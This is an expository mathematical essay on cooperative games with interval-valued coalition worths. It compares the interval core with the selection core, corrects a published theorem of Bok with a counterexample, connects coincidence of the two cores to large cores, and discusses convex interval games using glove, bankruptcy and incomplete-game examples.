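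If x comes from the interval payoffs [a_i, b_i], then a and b are the vectors we need. Conversely, given such a and b, we have a_i ≤ x_i ≤ b_i, so each [a_i, b_i] is an interval. Together these intervals form an element of the interval core, and x takes one number from each. The theorem about I-balanced games omits the condition a_i ≤ b_i, which holds here because x_i lies between a_i and b_i.

This is Bok and Hladík's criterion in slightly different notation. It requires nonnegative vectors l and u such that x − l lies in the core of L and x + u lies in the core of U. For a given x, two independent linear programs, one for l and one for u, test whether such vectors exist.

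The criterion shows that the selection core contains every generated payoff. If a ≤ x ≤ b, with a in the core of L and b in the core of U, then x(S) ≥ a(S) ≥ L(S) for every coalition S, and L(N) = a(N) ≤ x(N) ≤ b(N) = U(N). These are the inequalities that define the selection core.

The reverse inclusion often fails, sometimes because the interval core is empty. In Bok and Hladík's example, two players have solo worths of [1, 3] each and a joint worth of [1, 4]. The payoff (2, 2) is in the core of the selection where each player earns 2 alone and they earn 4 together. But in the lower game, each earns 1 alone and they earn only 1 together, so its core is empty, which makes the interval core empty too.

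### What the partners lose

The two partners' interval core is non-empty but leaves out much of the selection core. The core of their lower game is the segment from (1, 9) to (8, 2). Every payoff x in the selection core satisfies x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ 2 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10, so one can lower x to a point on this segment.

Raising is harder. The core of the upper game runs from (3, 9) to (7, 5), so one can raise x to a point on it only if x₁ ≤ 7, x₂ ≤ 9 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12. The generated payoffs are therefore those with

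x₁ ≤ 7, x₂ ≤ 9, and 10 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12.

(The lower bounds of 1 and 2 follow from these.) The region has corners (1, 9), (7, 3), (7, 5) and (3, 9) and area 10, while the selection core has area 16. Payoffs that give partner 1 more than 7 make up 4 units of the difference, and payoffs that give partner 2 more than 9 make up the other 2.

| Total | Partner 1's payoff in the selection core | Partner 1's payoff generated by the interval core | Partner 1's payoff stable in every selection with that total |
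|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 5 |
| 11 | 1 to 9 | 2 to 7 | 3 to 6 |
| 12 | 1 to 10 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |

The interval core cannot generate (1, 11), a corner of the selection core. This payoff is stable in the selection where the business earns 12 and partner 1 could earn only 1 alone. In any interval agreement, the high ends of the partners' intervals add up to 12, the most the business can earn. Since 1 and 11 also add up to 12, an agreement that generated (1, 11) would need 1 as the high end of partner 1's interval. But that high end must be at least 3, because partner 1 might earn 3 alone.

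As the total grows, the partners' bargaining range widens from 7 to 9 in the selection core but narrows from 6 to 4 among the generated payoffs. It narrows because the interval core pairs the highest total with the highest solo worths, so in the best year each partner also has the best alternative. At a total of 12, the generated payoffs are the same as those that are stable whatever the solo worths are.

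When the total is 10, the interval core is much more permissive. It allows (1, 9), which is unstable if partner 1 could earn more than 1 alone. It excludes (8, 2) only because partner 2 would get too little in a better year.

The interval core loses nothing by omitting (1, 11) if the partners' solo earnings peak whenever the joint business does, because (1, 11) could then never be stable. If the worths vary separately, (1, 11) could be stable, and omitting it is a loss.

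### Checking fewer payoffs

The criterion has to hold for every payoff in the selection core, and there are usually infinitely many. Bok and Hladík reduce the checking by showing that if the interval core generates q and r, it also generates every x with q ≤ x ≤ r. This follows because some a in the core of L satisfies a ≤ q ≤ x, and some b in the core of U satisfies x ≤ r ≤ b.

So it is enough to apply the test for lowering to the minimal payoffs of the selection core and the test for raising to the maximal ones. A payoff is minimal if no other payoff in the set gives everyone the same or less, and maximal if no other gives everyone the same or more. The maximal payoffs are the ones that add up to U(N), since any smaller total leaves room to give somebody more.

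There may still be infinitely many payoffs to check. In the partners' game, the minimal payoffs form the segment from (1, 9) to (8, 2), and the maximal payoffs form the segment from (1, 11) to (10, 2). But the selection core is a polytope, and the payoffs generated by the interval core form a convex set because the interval core is convex. So if the interval core generates every corner of the selection core, it generates every other payoff in it too. The partners' selection core has four corners, and the interval core generates only one of them, (1, 9).

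Bok and Hladík also looked at games whose lower and upper games are both additive, meaning that each coalition earns exactly the sum of what its members would earn alone. They proved that the interval core then generates the payoff vector that gives each player their lowest solo worth. Every payoff vector in the selection core gives each player at least that much, so only the maximal payoffs remain to be checked.

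The two cores allow different payoffs in all of these games, except those with no uncertainty or only one player. Suppose the partners' solo worths are [1, 3] and [2, 5], and their joint worth is the sum, [3, 8]. The lower core is the single point (1, 2) and the upper core the single point (3, 5), so the payoffs generated by the interval core form the rectangle between them, with area 6. The selection core is the triangle with corners (1, 2), (6, 2) and (1, 7), with area 12.5. In general, the selection core lets any one player take all the uncertain money, while the interval core gives each player at most the width of their own interval of it. The two match only if each player's width equals the sum of all the widths, which with two or more players requires every width to be zero.

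### A false theorem and its repair

Bok's 2018 paper includes results on when the two sets coincide and when they differ. They coincide if the selection core is empty, because then both are empty. They coincide if every worth is exact, because then both cores are the ordinary core. Bok also gives an infinite family of games with uncertain worths in which the sets coincide. In these games, every coalition S smaller than N has the exact worth 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of its members, and the n players together have the worth [n, n + b] for some positive b.

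The payoffs in the selection core of such a game are those that give every player at least 1 and add up to between n and n + b. One can lower each of them to (1, …, 1), which is the only core payoff of the lower game. One can also raise each of them into the core of the upper game by giving player 1 whatever is missing from n + b. (The printed proof has a slip at this point, because the amounts listed for raising x already include x itself, so they count it twice. The result is correct.)

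Bok's main theorem is false. Under the theorem, the interval core and the selection core allow different payoffs whenever the upper game and the favourable selection both have non-empty cores. In the favourable selection, the grand coalition earns U(N) and every other coalition S earns L(S). The assumption about this selection is also unnecessary, since every core payoff of the upper game is a core payoff of the favourable selection.

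The two-player game from Bok's own family is a counterexample:

w(1) = w(2) = [1, 1], w(12) = [2, 2 + b].

Its upper game and its favourable selection are the same game, with solo worths of 1, a joint worth of 2 + b and a non-empty core. The theorem therefore implies that the two sets differ, but both are the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1 + b, 1) and (1, 1 + b). Any ordinary game with a non-empty core is also a counterexample, since Bok had shown a page earlier that the two sets coincide for such games.

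The last step of the proof is wrong. Bok constructs a payoff that adds up to U(N) and gives some smaller coalition S exactly L(S), then concludes that this payoff lies outside the core of the upper game. This follows only if U(S) is greater than L(S). If S has an exact worth, the two are equal, and S can demand no more than L(S).

With the missing assumption added, the argument works and becomes simpler. *The two sets differ whenever the upper game has a non-empty core, there are at least two players, and every coalition smaller than N has an interval of positive width.*

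Take any x in the core of the upper game. Every smaller coalition S receives at least U(S), which is more than L(S). Now move money from player 1 to player 2 until some coalition that contains player 1 but not player 2 receives exactly its lowest worth. This must happen, since player 1 alone is such a coalition. The new payoff y adds up to U(N) and gives every coalition at least its lowest worth, so it is in the selection core. No player's payoff in y can be raised without lowering another's, because the total is already at its maximum. But y is not in the core of the upper game, because the coalition that reached its lowest worth now gets less than its highest worth. So the interval core does not generate y.

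If the upper game has an empty core instead, the interval core is empty and generates nothing. The two cases together give a blunt result. *If there are at least two players and every coalition smaller than N has an uncertain worth, the interval core and the selection core allow the same payoffs only when neither allows any.*

The proof needs positive widths only for the coalitions that contain player 1 but not player 2, and any other pair of players could replace 1 and 2. In a three-player game with a balanced upper game, uncertain worths for {1} and {1, 3} are enough. In a two-player game, one uncertain single-player worth is enough.

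Most of Bok's corollaries still hold, because they assume that every interval has positive width. One of them is that no strongly balanced game with such intervals coincides, which is true if we also assume at least two players. Bok's closing summary, that the strongly balanced games and two classes of convex games "are not core-coincident", is easier to misread. By Bok's definition, a class is not core-coincident if at least one game in it fails to coincide, so other games in the class may still coincide. The counterexample above does, and it belongs to all three classes.

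The interval core and the selection core can also allow the same payoffs when the worths of smaller coalitions are uncertain. Suppose three players can each earn exactly 1 alone, any pair can earn between 0.5 and 2, and all three together can earn between 3 and 3 + b. A stable payoff gives each player at least 1, so every pair gets at least 2, the most it could earn on its own, and has no reason to leave.

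### When only the total is uncertain

The counterexample is a reason to look at games in which every coalition except N has an exact worth. These games are a reasonable model of a new joint venture. The participants know from experience what they earn in their present groupings, but they have never all worked together.

In these games, every coalition smaller than N has a fixed worth, so any payoff in the selection core can be raised to a core payoff of the upper game. If its total is below U(N), giving the difference to any player brings the total to U(N), and every smaller coalition still receives at least its worth. The two sets therefore coincide exactly when every payoff in the selection core can also be lowered to a core payoff of the lower game.

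William Sharkey studied this property of ordinary games in 1982. The upper core of a game v is the set of payoff vectors x with x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, including N, so the total x(N) may exceed v(N). The game has a *large core* if for every x in the upper core there is a core payoff y ≤ x. Estévez-Fernández (2011), in *New Characterizations for Largeness of the Core*, explains the idea as a requirement that no player should have to lose when only the worth of the grand coalition rises.

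If only w(N) is uncertain, the selection core is the set of payoffs in the lower game's upper core that total at most U(N). So if the lower game has a large core, the interval core and the selection core allow the same payoffs for every U(N). The converse also holds, because every payoff in the upper core has a finite total and so lies in the selection core when U(N) is large enough.

The lower game's core is large even if the two sets coincide for only one upper end above L(N), provided the selection core is not empty. The interval core is then also non-empty, and so is the lower game's core. Suppose that the lower game's core is not large, so that some y in the upper core cannot be lowered to a core payoff. By the separation theorem for convex sets, there are non-negative weights for the players under which y has a smaller weighted total than every core payoff. Let z be a core payoff with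 the smallest weighted total, and mix a little of y into it. The mixture is in the upper core, and its ordinary total exceeds L(N) by as little as we like. Its weighted total is smaller than that of any core payoff, and lowering its entries cannot raise that total, so the mixture cannot be lowered to a core payoff. The two sets therefore differ for every upper end above L(N), however close.

An example from Estévez-Fernández shows how this happens. Player 1 can earn 1 with either player 2 or player 3. Players 2 and 3 earn nothing without player 1, nobody earns anything alone, and all three together earn 1.5. In a stable division, each pair with player 1 gets at least 1, so 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. Since the three payoffs add up to 1.5, player 1 gets at least 0.5. If the total is 2 instead, this bound falls to 0, and (0, 1, 1) is stable.

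Now let w(N) = [1.5, 2] and keep the other worths. The selection core contains (0, 1, 1), but the interval core cannot generate it, because player 1's interval has to start at 0.5 or higher. Unlike the partners' missing payoff (1, 11), this one does not depend on an unlikely combination of worths. The smaller coalitions' worths are exact, so (0, 1, 1) is certain to be stable if the total is 2. The interval core leaves it out only because player 1 would get less when the total is 2 than when it is 1.5, which an interval payoff cannot represent. If w(N) = [1.5, 1.5 + ε], the payoff (0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε) is missing for the same reason.

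If the lower end is 2 instead of 1.5, the core of the lower game is large and the sets coincide for every upper end. Estévez-Fernández credits *Prosperity properties of TU-games*, by van Gellekom, Potters and Reijnierse, with showing that largeness of the core is a prosperity property, meaning that it appears once the worth of the grand coalition is high enough and remains as that worth rises further. So when the smaller coalitions have exact worths, the two approaches always allow the same payoffs if the joint venture is profitable enough.

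### Testing for a large core

Finding the threshold requires a test that uses only the worths, and Estévez-Fernández provides one. A minimal cover is a collection of coalitions, other than N by itself, that together include every player but would not if any coalition were dropped. In the example, {1, 2} and {1, 3} form a minimal cover that counts player 1 twice, which gives one surplus membership. For games without negative worths, the core is large exactly when the worths in every minimal cover add up to at most v(N) plus the most that the surplus memberships could earn by themselves. Any game can be put in this form by a shift that does not affect whether its core is large.

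With three players, there are seven minimal covers. Four are partitions of the players, and they give conditions from the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. The other three consist of two pairs with a common member i, and they require

v(ij) + v(ik) ≤ v(N) + v(i).

In the example, this becomes 1 + 1 ≤ v(N) + 0, which gives the threshold of 2. There are 48 minimal covers for four players and 461 for five, so the test soon becomes laborious.

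The test is easy to pass in convex games, in which a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one, because they all have large cores. Sharkey remarked that the converse holds for three players, but Estévez-Fernández points out that it can fail if some coalitions earn less together than apart. In one such game from Bok's family, three players earn 1 each alone, ½ in any pair and 3 together. The core is large and contains only (1, 1, 1), but the game is not convex.

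If an ordinary game has a large core, its core is also a stable set, meaning that every imputation outside the core is dominated by some core payoff. Estévez-Fernández proves the converse for games with at most five players. Van Gellekom and colleagues had already found a six-player game whose core is stable but not large. So in games with at most five players where only the total is uncertain, the interval core and the selection core allow the same payoffs exactly when the lower game has a stable core.

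Azrieli and Lehrer (2007), in *Extendable Cooperative Games*, give another equivalent property, strong extendability. Suppose a coalition's members receive payoffs that give every group within it at least its worth, and no member's payoff can be reduced without violating this condition. If the game has a large core, some core payoff of the whole game gives these members exactly those amounts. Azrieli and Lehrer have in mind growing organisations, such as a public company that adds services and would like to keep its existing prices. With a large core, a group that has settled on a stable division can keep it when newcomers join.

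### The general case

The two halves of the criterion can now be combined into a test for any interval game. Suppose that the selection core is not empty and that w(N) has positive width. *The interval core and the selection core allow the same payoffs exactly when*

1. *the lower game has a large core, and*
2. *no coalition S smaller than N has a highest worth U(S) above the least it receives in the core of the favourable selection.*

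The first condition covers lowering. Whether one can lower a payoff depends only on the lower game, and the payoffs to be lowered are those in the lower game's upper core with a total of at most U(N). This is the same problem as when only the total is uncertain, so the mixing argument applies unchanged.

The second condition concerns raising payoffs to reach the core of the upper game. The payoffs in the selection core that add up to U(N) are the core payoffs of the favourable selection. None of them can be raised, so each must already be in the core of the upper game, and so must give every smaller coalition S at least U(S). If they all do, one can also raise any payoff in the selection core with a smaller total into the core of the upper game, by giving one player the difference. To check the condition, one can solve a linear program for each smaller coalition S to find the least it receives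 in the core of the favourable selection, and compare that minimum with U(S).

If w(N) is a single number, every payoff in the selection core is already in the core of the lower game, so only the second condition matters. The bankruptcy game with claims in [60, 70] and [80, 90] on an estate of 100 fails that condition, because the selection core allows creditor 1 a payoff as low as 10, but creditor 1's worth might be 20.

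Neither condition implies the other. The partners' game satisfies the first, as does every two-player game in which the lowest solo worths add up to no more than the lowest total. The partners' game fails the second because partner 1 receives as little as 1 in the favourable selection but might earn 3 alone. The game with w(N) = [1.5, 2] satisfies the second and fails the first.

No one seems to have published this test. In 2018 Bok still described the problem as only partly solved, and Kunst's 2023 seminar slides from Charles University in Prague, *Interval games*, present only the inclusion and Bok and Hladík's criterion. The relevant material was available from the start, since Alparslan Gök's thesis lists Azrieli and Lehrer's article and another on large cores in its references.

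If the lower game is convex, the two conditions reduce to U(S) = L(S) for every coalition S smaller than N. The first condition always holds, because convex games have large cores. For the second, the favourable selection is also convex, because it differs from the lower game only in having a higher worth for N. Grabisch and Lorenzini recall that if players join a convex game one at a time and each receives the worth they add, the resulting payoff is in the core whatever the order. If the members of S join first, together they receive exactly L(S). So every smaller coalition S receives just L(S) in some core payoff of the favourable selection, and the second condition then requires U(S) = L(S).

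When the lower game is convex, the two cores allow the same payoffs if and only if every coalition smaller than N has an exact worth. Bok's corollary on convex games assumes that every interval has positive width to show that the two cores differ, but one coalition smaller than N with an uncertain worth is enough.

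## Whether coalition worths vary independently

A selection takes one number from each interval, in any combination. For the partners, one selection has solo worths of 3 and 5, the most each could earn alone, and a joint worth of 10, the least the joint business could earn. Another has solo worths of 1 and 2 and a joint worth of 12. The intervals do not show whether either combination could occur in the same year.

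Suppose a modeller lists the ordinary games that could occur and then writes down each coalition's lowest and highest worth. The selections of the resulting interval game include every game on the list, and usually others that cannot occur. These extra games can enlarge the selection core and shrink the strong core. The selection core contains any payoff that is stable in at least one selection, so an impossible selection can add a payoff that is stable in no listed game. The strong core requires stability in every selection, so an impossible selection can remove a payoff that is stable in every listed game.

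Two worths vary independently in this sense if any value of one can occur together with any value of the other. The condition does not concern probability, so the two worths can still be closely correlated.

### One price for every pair of gloves

In Alparslan Gök's glove game, players 1 and 2 each own a left glove, player 3 owns a right glove, and a pair sells for between 10 and 20. The three uncertain worths, w(13), w(23) and w(123), are all [10, 20]. Suppose every buyer pays the same price p, which nobody knows yet. The true game is then v(13) = v(23) = v(123) = p, and every other coalition is worth 0.

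A core payoff of this game divides p and gives players 1 and 3 at least p between them, which leaves nothing for player 2. Players 2 and 3 must also receive at least p between them, which leaves nothing for player 1, so the only core payoff is (0, 0, p). Over all possible prices, the core payoffs form the segment from (0, 0, 10) to (0, 0, 20).

The interval core gives exactly this answer, because its only agreement, ([0, 0], [0, 0], [10, 20]), generates the same segment.

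The selection core contains much more. Its conditions are that no payoff is negative, that x₁ + x₃ ≥ 10 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 10, and that the total lies between 10 and 20. The payoff (10, 10, 0) meets all of them. It is stable in the selection

v(13) = v(23) = 10, v(123) = 20,

because players 1 and 3 receive 10, players 2 and 3 receive 10, and the payoffs add up to 20. But all three worths are the price of one pair of gloves, so this selection needs the price to be 10 and 20 at once. In the resulting division, player 3 gets nothing, although nobody can sell a pair without player 3's glove.

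For a total of t, the conditions let players 1 and 2 each receive anything from 0 to t − 10, and player 3 gets the rest. The selection core is therefore a pyramid with its tip at (0, 0, 10) and the corners of its base at (0, 0, 20), (10, 0, 10), (0, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 0). The payoffs that are stable at some price form only one edge of this pyramid.

Impossible selections also make the game look less stable than it is. A selection of the glove game has a non-empty core only if the three players together earn at least as much as either pair. The selections form a cube with one axis for each uncertain worth, and this condition holds in one third of the cube. The interval game is therefore not strongly balanced, even though a stable division exists at every price.

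### The same intervals from other markets

Now suppose there are two towns with separate prices. Players 1 and 3 can sell in the first at a price p, players 2 and 3 can sell in the second at a price q, and all three together can choose the town with the higher price. Both prices lie between 10 and 20, so the intervals are the same as before. If p is the higher price, the total is p. In a stable payoff, player 2 again gets nothing, and player 1 can now get anything up to p − q because player 1's town offers that much more. The payoff (10, 0, 10) is stable when p = 20 and q = 10, but (10, 10, 0) is still never stable. The stable payoffs fill two triangular faces of the pyramid.

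Suppose a third buyer, a city shop, deals only with all three players together and offers a price r, also between 10 and 20. The three players then earn the highest of p, q and r. If the towns pay 10 and the shop pays 20, then (10, 10, 0) is stable, because player 3 cannot reach the shop without both of the others. Every point of the pyramid is now stable for some prices, so the selection core contains exactly the payoffs that can be stable. But two thirds of the cube is still impossible, because the three players together never earn less than a pair.

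If the three can sell only to the shop, while each pair that leaves can sell in its town, every selection can occur. The failure of strong balancedness then reflects a real possibility that the towns pay more than the shop and no division is stable.

One interval game can represent four markets with three different sets of stable payoffs, and the modeller cannot determine from the intervals alone which is right.

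### Worths that rise in step

The interval core succeeded with a single price because all the worths rise together. This works in general. Suppose that when the total has risen a fraction θ of the way from L(N) to U(N), the worth of every other coalition has risen the same fraction of the way through its own interval. Take any interval-core agreement with low ends a and high ends b, and pay each player a_i + θ(b_i − a_i). Coalition S then receives

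(1 − θ)·a(S) + θ·b(S) ≥ (1 − θ)·L(S) + θ·U(S),

and the right-hand side is its worth. The agreement is therefore stable at every stage.

The two partners' coalition worths might rise and fall together if all their possible businesses depend on the number of tourists. If their joint worth were 11, the midpoint of its interval, their solo worths would also be at their midpoints, 2 and 3.5, and partner 1 could get between 2 and 7.5. If instead partner 1 would run a bakery alone, partner 2 a boatyard alone, and the two together a hotel for business travellers, a good year for the hotel could be a bad one for the bakery and the boatyard, so the full set of selections would be a better model.

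| Total | Partner 1's payoff if every combination is possible | Partner 1's payoff if worths rise in step | Partner 1's payoff generated by the interval core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| 11 | 1 to 9 | 2 to 7.5 | 2 to 7 |
| 12 | 1 to 10 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |

The selection core has area 16, the set of payoffs that could be stable in the tourist case has area 11, and the interval core has area 10. The interval core leaves out only a thin triangle of payoffs near (8, 2), while the selection core includes an extra area of 5 where payoffs could never be stable. The coincidence criterion compares the two cores only with each other, so it cannot show which of them fits the facts.

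Dependence matters less if the total is known. The selection core is then the core of the lower game and the strong core is the core of the upper game, so mixed selections affect neither. In the bankruptcies for which Dimitrov, Tijs and Branzei invented the model, the estate is known and only the claims are uncertain. Suppose three creditors have claims between 40 and 50 on an estate of 100. Creditor 1's worth is 20 only if the other two both claim 40, and the worth of creditors 1 and 2 together is 50 only if creditor 3 claims 50. These cannot both happen, so some selections are impossible. But the lower and upper games are both possible, because all the worths are lowest when every claim is 50 and highest when every claim is 40. If the estate is uncertain and the claims are known, one unknown number determines every worth, much as the price of gloves does.

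### Games with missing worths

Intervals also arise when people know some worths exactly and others not at all. Stephen Willson's 1993 article introduced such games, and Masuya and Inuiguchi later took them up again in *Toward the Theory of Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information*. Worths are usually missing because finding them takes a lot of work. In *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games*, Úradník, Sychrovský and colleagues (2024) give the example of explaining a machine-learning model by treating its input features as players. The worth of a set of features is how well the model performs with those features alone, and finding it means retraining the model.

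A completion of such a game is an ordinary game that agrees with all the known worths. Without further assumptions a missing worth could be any number, so researchers assume that the true game has some property. The most common is superadditivity, which means that two coalitions with no members in common earn at least as much together as apart: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). If the known worths are non-negative and include v(N) and the worths of all single players, the bounds on a missing worth v(S) follow in two steps.

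1. For the lower bound, split S into coalitions with known worths in every possible way, and take the largest sum.
2. For the upper bound, take a coalition T that contains S and has a known worth. Subtract from v(T) the lower bound for the players in T but outside S, since they could earn that much by themselves. Do this for every such T and keep the smallest result.

Suppose three players can earn 1, 2 and 3 alone and 12 together, and nobody knows what the pairs can earn.

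| Pair | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 12 − 1 = 11 |

Černý, Bok and colleagues (2020), in *Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games*, point out that bounds of this kind define an interval game. It contains all the completions, and no narrower intervals would do. (They print the upper bound for a missing worth as v(N), here 12, which is right only if the players outside the coalition earn nothing alone. Their formula for the extreme completions gives the correct 9, 10 and 11.)

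In this example every selection is superadditive. Bok and Hladík proved that this happens exactly when U(S) + U(T) ≤ L(S ∪ T) for all disjoint non-empty coalitions S and T, and the bounds above satisfy this condition. In *大きな提携の提携値が不明な協力ゲームとその Shapley値の考察*, Masuya and Inuiguchi (2011) studied games in which the worths of large coalitions are missing. They showed that if the only missing worths are those of coalitions that lack just one player, these worths can vary independently within their bounds and the game remains superadditive. This is because no superadditivity condition then involves two missing worths.

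Coalition worths in a superadditive game cannot always vary independently within their intervals. Suppose four players earn nothing alone and 10 all together, and no other worth is known. Superadditivity then puts each pair's worth in the interval [0, 10]. One selection assigns 10 to players 1 and 2 together and 10 to players 3 and 4 together, but superadditivity would then require all four to earn at least 20.

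With three players, a stronger assumption has the same effect. Suppose the players know their game is convex, so that nobody adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one. Besides superadditivity, this requires v(ij) + v(ik) ≤ v(N) + v(i) for any two pairs that share a player i. The bounds in the table do not change. For example, players 1 and 2 can still earn 9, but then v(13) can be at most 12 + 1 − 9 = 4 and v(23) at most 12 + 2 − 9 = 5. If one pair earns its most, the other two must earn their least, so the selection in which all three pairs earn their most is not convex.

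A pair's bonus is the amount by which its worth exceeds the sum of its members' solo worths. Each pair's bonus lies between 0 and 6. The table also includes a third assumption, positivity, under which every group of players has a non-negative bonus and a coalition's worth is the sum of the bonuses of all the groups inside it, counting each player's solo worth as a bonus.

| Assumption | Possible bonuses for the three pairs | Share of the box of selections | Does every completion have a non-empty core? |
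|---|---|---|---|
| Superadditive | Any, from 0 to 6 each | All | No |
| Convex | Any two add up to at most 6 | One quarter | Yes |
| Positive | All three add up to at most 6 | One sixth | Yes |

The three assumptions produce the same interval game, which is not strongly balanced because the pairs' highest worths would require a total of (9 + 10 + 11)/2 = 15. A stable division may not exist if the players know only that their game is superadditive, but one always exists if they know that it is convex. In the convex case, the lack of strong balancedness wrongly suggests that a stable division might not exist.

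The assumption also affects how much the players can hope for. Úradník and colleagues suppose that each player claims their Shapley value, which is their average contribution over all orders of arrival, in the completion most favourable to them. They call the amount by which the total claims exceed v(N) the cumulative utopian gap. In the example, superadditivity lets the players claim 5, 6 and 7, a total of 18, so the gap is 6. Player 1's claim relies on a completion in which both pairs containing player 1 earn their maximum. Convexity rules out that completion and reduces the claims to 4, 5 and 6, which halves the gap to 3 without narrowing any interval.

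### Measuring the missing worths

A missing worth, unlike next year's glove price, may already have a definite value that somebody could find out. *A Partially Defined Game with Payments* (Masuya, 2024) studies when finding it out is worth the cost. In its example, four players earn 8, 4, 2 and 0 alone and 25 together. Examining all pairs costs 1 and examining all triples costs another 4, which the players pay from their joint earnings. A version of the Shapley value for incomplete games gives player 4 a payoff of 2.75 at first, 0.25 once the pairs are known and 0 once the triples are known too.

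The first round moves money from player 4 to players 2 and 3, which one might defend as fairer. The second round leaves all four players worse off than they were after the first, because the total falls from 24 to 20. Masuya's rule stops only if some coalition of the size just examined earns at least as much as the group's remaining total. The best pair earns 15, so the rule goes on to the triples anyway.

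Masuya also notes that a worth can be missing because the coalition cannot form, for instance because its members' ideologies clash. The mathematics of the two cases is the same, but the stability conditions should differ. If players 1 and 2 will never work together, they cannot threaten to leave together, and a cautious division need not give them 9. The modeller should drop the stability condition for that pair instead of giving the pair an interval.

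### What to ask about the uncertainty

A modeller can start by writing each worth as a formula in the unknowns, such as prices, claims or demand. In the glove game with one price, three worths are uncertain but all depend on that price, so most selections are impossible. Known relations between the worths, such as those that hold because a group can let some members work without the rest, rule out further selections.

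Each solution suits different assumptions about which worths can occur. The selection core is exactly right if, at every possible total, all the smaller coalitions could be at their lowest worths together. Requiring stability in every selection with a given total is exactly right if each smaller coalition could reach its highest worth at that total, though not necessarily at the same time as the others, because the requirement applies to each coalition separately. The interval core suits worths that rise in step, provided that no player's payoff has to fall as the total rises.

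If the modeller can list the possible states of the world, it is better to keep a whole game for each state than to reduce the games to intervals. Grabisch and Lorenzini describe such a model by Bossert and colleagues, in which an agreement lists a division for each of two states. For each coalition, only the state with the smaller surplus over its own worth counts, and one agreement beats another if that surplus is higher for every coalition. Suppose the partners split 10 equally in a bad year, when their solo worths are 1 and 2, and 12 equally in a good year, when these are 3 and 5. Their surpluses are 4 and 3 in the bad year and 3 and 1 in the good year. Both surpluses are smaller in the good year, when they total 12 − 8 = 4, so no other agreement can give both partners more than 3 and 1.

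Even if nothing is known about the source of the uncertainty, the intervals can settle whether some proposed payoffs are stable. A payoff outside the selection core can never be stable, and a payoff that is stable in every selection with its total will be stable whenever that total occurs. The interval core gives neither guarantee if the worths vary separately. For the partners, it excludes (1, 11), which can be stable, and includes (1, 9), which can be unstable.

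## Two definitions of a convex interval game

An ordinary game v is called convex when any two of its coalitions, S and T, satisfy

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T),

or equivalently, when no player adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Such a game always has a non-empty core, as Lloyd Shapley proved in 1971, because the core contains the payoffs that players get by joining one at a time and receiving what they add. Game theorists call these payoffs marginal vectors, and they call the set of all weighted averages of them the Weber set. The Weber set contains the core of every game, and the two sets are equal exactly when the game is convex.

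When worths are intervals, "adds" and "less" can each be defined in two ways. What a player adds is the difference between two intervals, calculated by either partial subtraction or Moore's subtraction. One interval can be less than another by being lower at each end or by lying entirely below it. Alparslan Gök and colleagues use partial subtraction and compare the ends. Bok and Hladík require every selection to be convex. Bok later showed that this is equivalent to using Moore's subtraction and requiring one difference to lie entirely below the other, although the two may touch.

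### Convex ends and convex widths

Alparslan Gök and colleagues call an interval game supermodular if its lower game L and upper game U are both convex, and convex if its length game is convex as well. Checking L and the length game is enough to establish convexity, because U is their sum and a sum of convex games is convex.

The definition includes the length game because partial subtraction defines the difference w(S ∪ i) − w(S) only if the coalition's interval does not get narrower when player i joins. An interval game is *size monotonic* if a coalition's interval is never wider than that of a larger coalition containing it. The two partners' game is not size monotonic, because the joint interval is narrower than partner 2's. A convex length game makes the interval game size monotonic, since a coalition's interval is then at least as wide as the combined widths of the intervals of any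 two parts it splits into. All the differences then exist, and the interval game is convex exactly when a player's contribution to a larger coalition is weakly better than the same player's contribution to a smaller one inside it.

For example, suppose any s people working together earn between f₁(s) and f₂(s). If f₁ and f₂ − f₁ are both convex increasing functions that start at 0, the game is convex. Each person who joins then adds at least as much to both the earnings and the uncertainty as the person before.

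This is a strict requirement. No interval in a size monotonic game is wider than w(N), so if the players know the total exactly, they must know every other worth exactly too. The original bankruptcy games, with a known estate and uncertain claims, are therefore convex in this sense only if all their worths are exact.

The length game can also fail to be convex in a bankruptcy with an uncertain estate. Alparslan Gök gives the example of two known claims of 70 and 80 on an estate between 100 and 140. The worths are w(1) = [20, 60], w(2) = [30, 70] and w(12) = [100, 140]. All three intervals have width 40, and 40 + 40 exceeds 40, so the length game is not convex. But the interval game is supermodular, and the actual bankruptcy game is convex whatever the estate turns out to be.

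*The interval core is non-empty whenever the lower game is convex and the upper game has a non-empty core*, with no condition on the length game. Any core payoff b of the upper game gives every coalition S at least U(S), and therefore at least L(S). Because convex games have large cores, some core payoff a of the lower game satisfies a ≤ b, and the intervals [a_i, b_i] form an element of the interval core. The theorem about I-balanced games is therefore true when the lower game is convex, and every supermodular interval game has a non-empty interval core.

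### Interval marginal vectors

Suppose the players in a size monotonic game arrive one at a time, and each receives the partial difference between the group's worths with and without them. These differences form an interval marginal vector. They add up to w(N), because partial subtraction undoes addition. For the same order of arrival, their low ends form the marginal vector of L and their high ends form the marginal vector of U.

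Alparslan Gök and colleagues prove that an interval game is convex exactly when its length game is convex and all its interval marginal vectors are in the interval core. The condition on the length game is needed because the condition on the marginal vectors does not imply it. If two players can each earn [0, 1] alone and [3, 4] together, the marginal vectors are ([0, 1], [3, 3]) and ([3, 3], [0, 1]). Both are in the interval core, but the length game is not convex because the individual widths add up to 2 and the joint width is 1.

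Without that assumption, a simpler equivalence holds. *All interval marginal vectors exist and lie in the interval core exactly when the game is supermodular and size monotonic.* The vectors all exist exactly when adding a player never narrows a coalition's interval, which is size monotonicity. They then all lie in the interval core exactly when every marginal vector of L is in the core of L and every marginal vector of U is in the core of U. By the ordinary theorem, this means that L and U are convex.

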